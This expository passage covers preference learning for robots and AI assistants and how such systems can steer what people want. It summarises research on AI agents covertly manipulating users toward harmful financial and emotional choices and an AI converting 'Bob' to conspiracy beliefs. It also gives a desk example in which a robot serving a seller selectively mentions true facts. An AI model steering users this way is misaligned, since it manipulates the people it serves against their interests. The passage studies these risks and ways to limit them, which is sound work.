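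The same three researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, now argue in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled. Their robot shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers. In one of their examples, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to someone nearby. A robot that assumes she considered everything will conclude that she doesn't much mind how close the mug comes to that person.

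The robot edits its belief about the human's reward weights before asking a question. It keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards what it has inferred about distance to the person, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects close to zero. It then chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about distance to the person, the two movements will differ mainly in that distance.

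The robot can also name the feature it wants her to consider. In the model, the probability that she prefers movement A to movement B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_f β_f · w_f · (φ_f(A) − φ_f(B))))

where w_f is the weight of feature f in her reward and β_f is how much attention she gives it. Suppose A stays one unit farther from the person, the weight on that distance is 2, and the movements are otherwise the same. She chooses A 88% of the time if β is 1. If β is 0, she chooses at random and her answer is useless, however much she would care if she noticed.

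In simulations with five questions, editing the belief improved the result by an average of 13.0% over a standard method. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each helped significantly, and they helped more together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

However, the researchers had told the participants all four objectives of the task and given the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore supports using such questions to correct for inattention, but it doesn't test them on someone who has never considered a feature. As in Armstrong's test case, the robot must already have the feature on its list.

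Pointing at one feature also has a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise that feature over the others. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, explained questions helped at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more of them. The robot learned about the neglected feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the rest.

At some point the robot should stop asking questions. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish between predictions that are uncertain because the assistant has too little data and those that are uncertain because the person's preference itself varies. More questions help only when data is missing. If the uncertainty persists after plenty of observation, they suggest rotating among acceptable options or choosing whichever is easiest to reverse. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

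### Helping and steering

A robot that chooses which examples to show also influences which preferences a person forms. It can do this without lying and without changing θ. Suppose the desk owner has also never thought about tidy cables, and that all three features have a weight of 1 in her reward:

| | Reach | Posture | Cables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Layout B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

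While she thinks only about reach, she chooses A. If the robot mentions posture, she switches to B, which now looks better by 6 to 3. If it then mentions cables, she switches back to A. A robot that stops after posture has moved her from the better layout to the worse one by telling her something true and relevant. A robot working for the company that sells B would have a reason to stop there.

People may not notice when an AI system steers them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective she can't see. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about tactics. Participants rated these agents much as they rated neutral ones,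 so a user's satisfaction with her assistant is poor evidence that it hasn't steered her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the long-term version, in which a system's objectives become part of what its user wants.

In CIRL, a robot has no reason to try to change θ, because θ is fixed by definition. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the robot's action affects the next θ as well as the next state:

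T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

By the paper's definition, a policy influences the reward if θ evolves differently under it than it would if the AI did nothing. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total becomes positive at the third step, so an AI that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will convert him if it has at least three steps.

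Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Which θ judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The one she has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| The one she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The one she has at the start | The AI may entrench it, or make her later self miserable |
| The ones she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
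| The one she has at each moment, if θ evolves as it would without the AI | Often leaves only inaction |
| The current one, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One that the designer selects | Someone has to justify the selection |
| All of them, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

The paper concludes that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Better reward learning wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the paper already assumes that the AI knows every possible θ and how θ changes.

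Their framework gives an awkward result for the original desk, with only reach and posture. Suppose a designer gives the owner one reward parameter before she thinks about posture and a different one afterward. Under the first, posture has no weight, so A is worth 3 to her and B is worth 2. Showing her a photograph that leads her to choose B makes the outcome worse by that first standard, so the rule in the last row forbids it. If the designer instead gives her one fixed θ, part of which she hadn't considered, the same photograph is worth 3 to her for every desk, even though her choices are the same in both models.

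Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable, since even asking people about their preferences helps to form them. They say designers should limit it instead, and propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, then capping the difference both at each step and in total. They add that the AI should not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences. Other constraints concern conflict among her preferences, whether she later endorses the result, and keeping her options open while the AI is unsure what she wants.

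How much the robot has influenced the desk owner depends on the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, the photograph changes her choices greatly and suddenly, so a strict cap would rule it out. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. A good adviser would have mentioned posture and cables, so by that standard a robot that mentions both has hardly influenced her, while a robot that mentions only posture has influenced her. The rule about factual error would not apply to the selective robot, because everything it told her was true. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of difference and the size of the caps for others to settle, and they have not tested the scheme.

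*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) offers a simpler standard for robots: influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's goals, is transparent and lets her refuse it. The desk robot could meet the last two conditions by listing every feature it knows about, explaining why it chose its examples and letting her ignore them. It is harder to judge whether the influence serves her goals while she is still working out what they are.

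### Telling learning from changing

A formal model can define the difference between the human learning about her reward and her reward changing. She is learning about it if the robot's actions change her beliefs, or the set of features she has considered, while θ stays the same. Her reward is changing if T changes θ. Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't make this distinction, because its θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

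If the desk owner chose A before she saw the photograph and B afterwards, she may have cared about posture all along without thinking of it, or the photograph may have made her care. Both explanations fit every choice she has made, so the robot needs some other kind of evidence to tell them apart.

Checking facts sometimes shows what a preference rests on. If she switched because the robot told her that a low screen causes neck pain, the robot can check the claim and correct it if it is false. If her new preference then disappears, it rested on a belief about the world. Kanwal and Tran mention their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories changed the students' educational preferences.

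A person's reports of her experience can help show whether she discovered a taste or developed a new one. If she enjoyed her first espresso, the robot helped her discover a taste she already had. If she disliked the first ten cups and now enjoys espresso, her taste has probably changed. A robot that sees only what she drinks can't tell these cases apart, so it would have to ask her after each cup.

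A designer with many users can also vary the order in which the robot introduces the features. Suppose half of them hear about posture first and the other half about cables first, and everyone hears about both before choosing. If people are only finding out what they already care about, the order shouldn't matter. If 80% of one group and 55% of the other choose A, then, apart from chance differences between the groups, the order decided the choice for at least 25% of people. For them, the robot did more than uncover a settled preference. Equal percentages would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, since a robot that pushed everyone towards A in both orders would produce them too.

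None of these checks helps when a person's earlier and later selves agree on the facts but disagree about what is good. Bob's conversion may be such a case. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so the formal model may not be enough to tell whether it is. They suggest letting people's rewards cover changes in the rewards themselves, so that someone could object to becoming a believer even if she would enjoy it afterwards. A robot could then ask the desk owner, before showing her any photographs, what kinds of influence she would welcome, though she may never have thought about that either.
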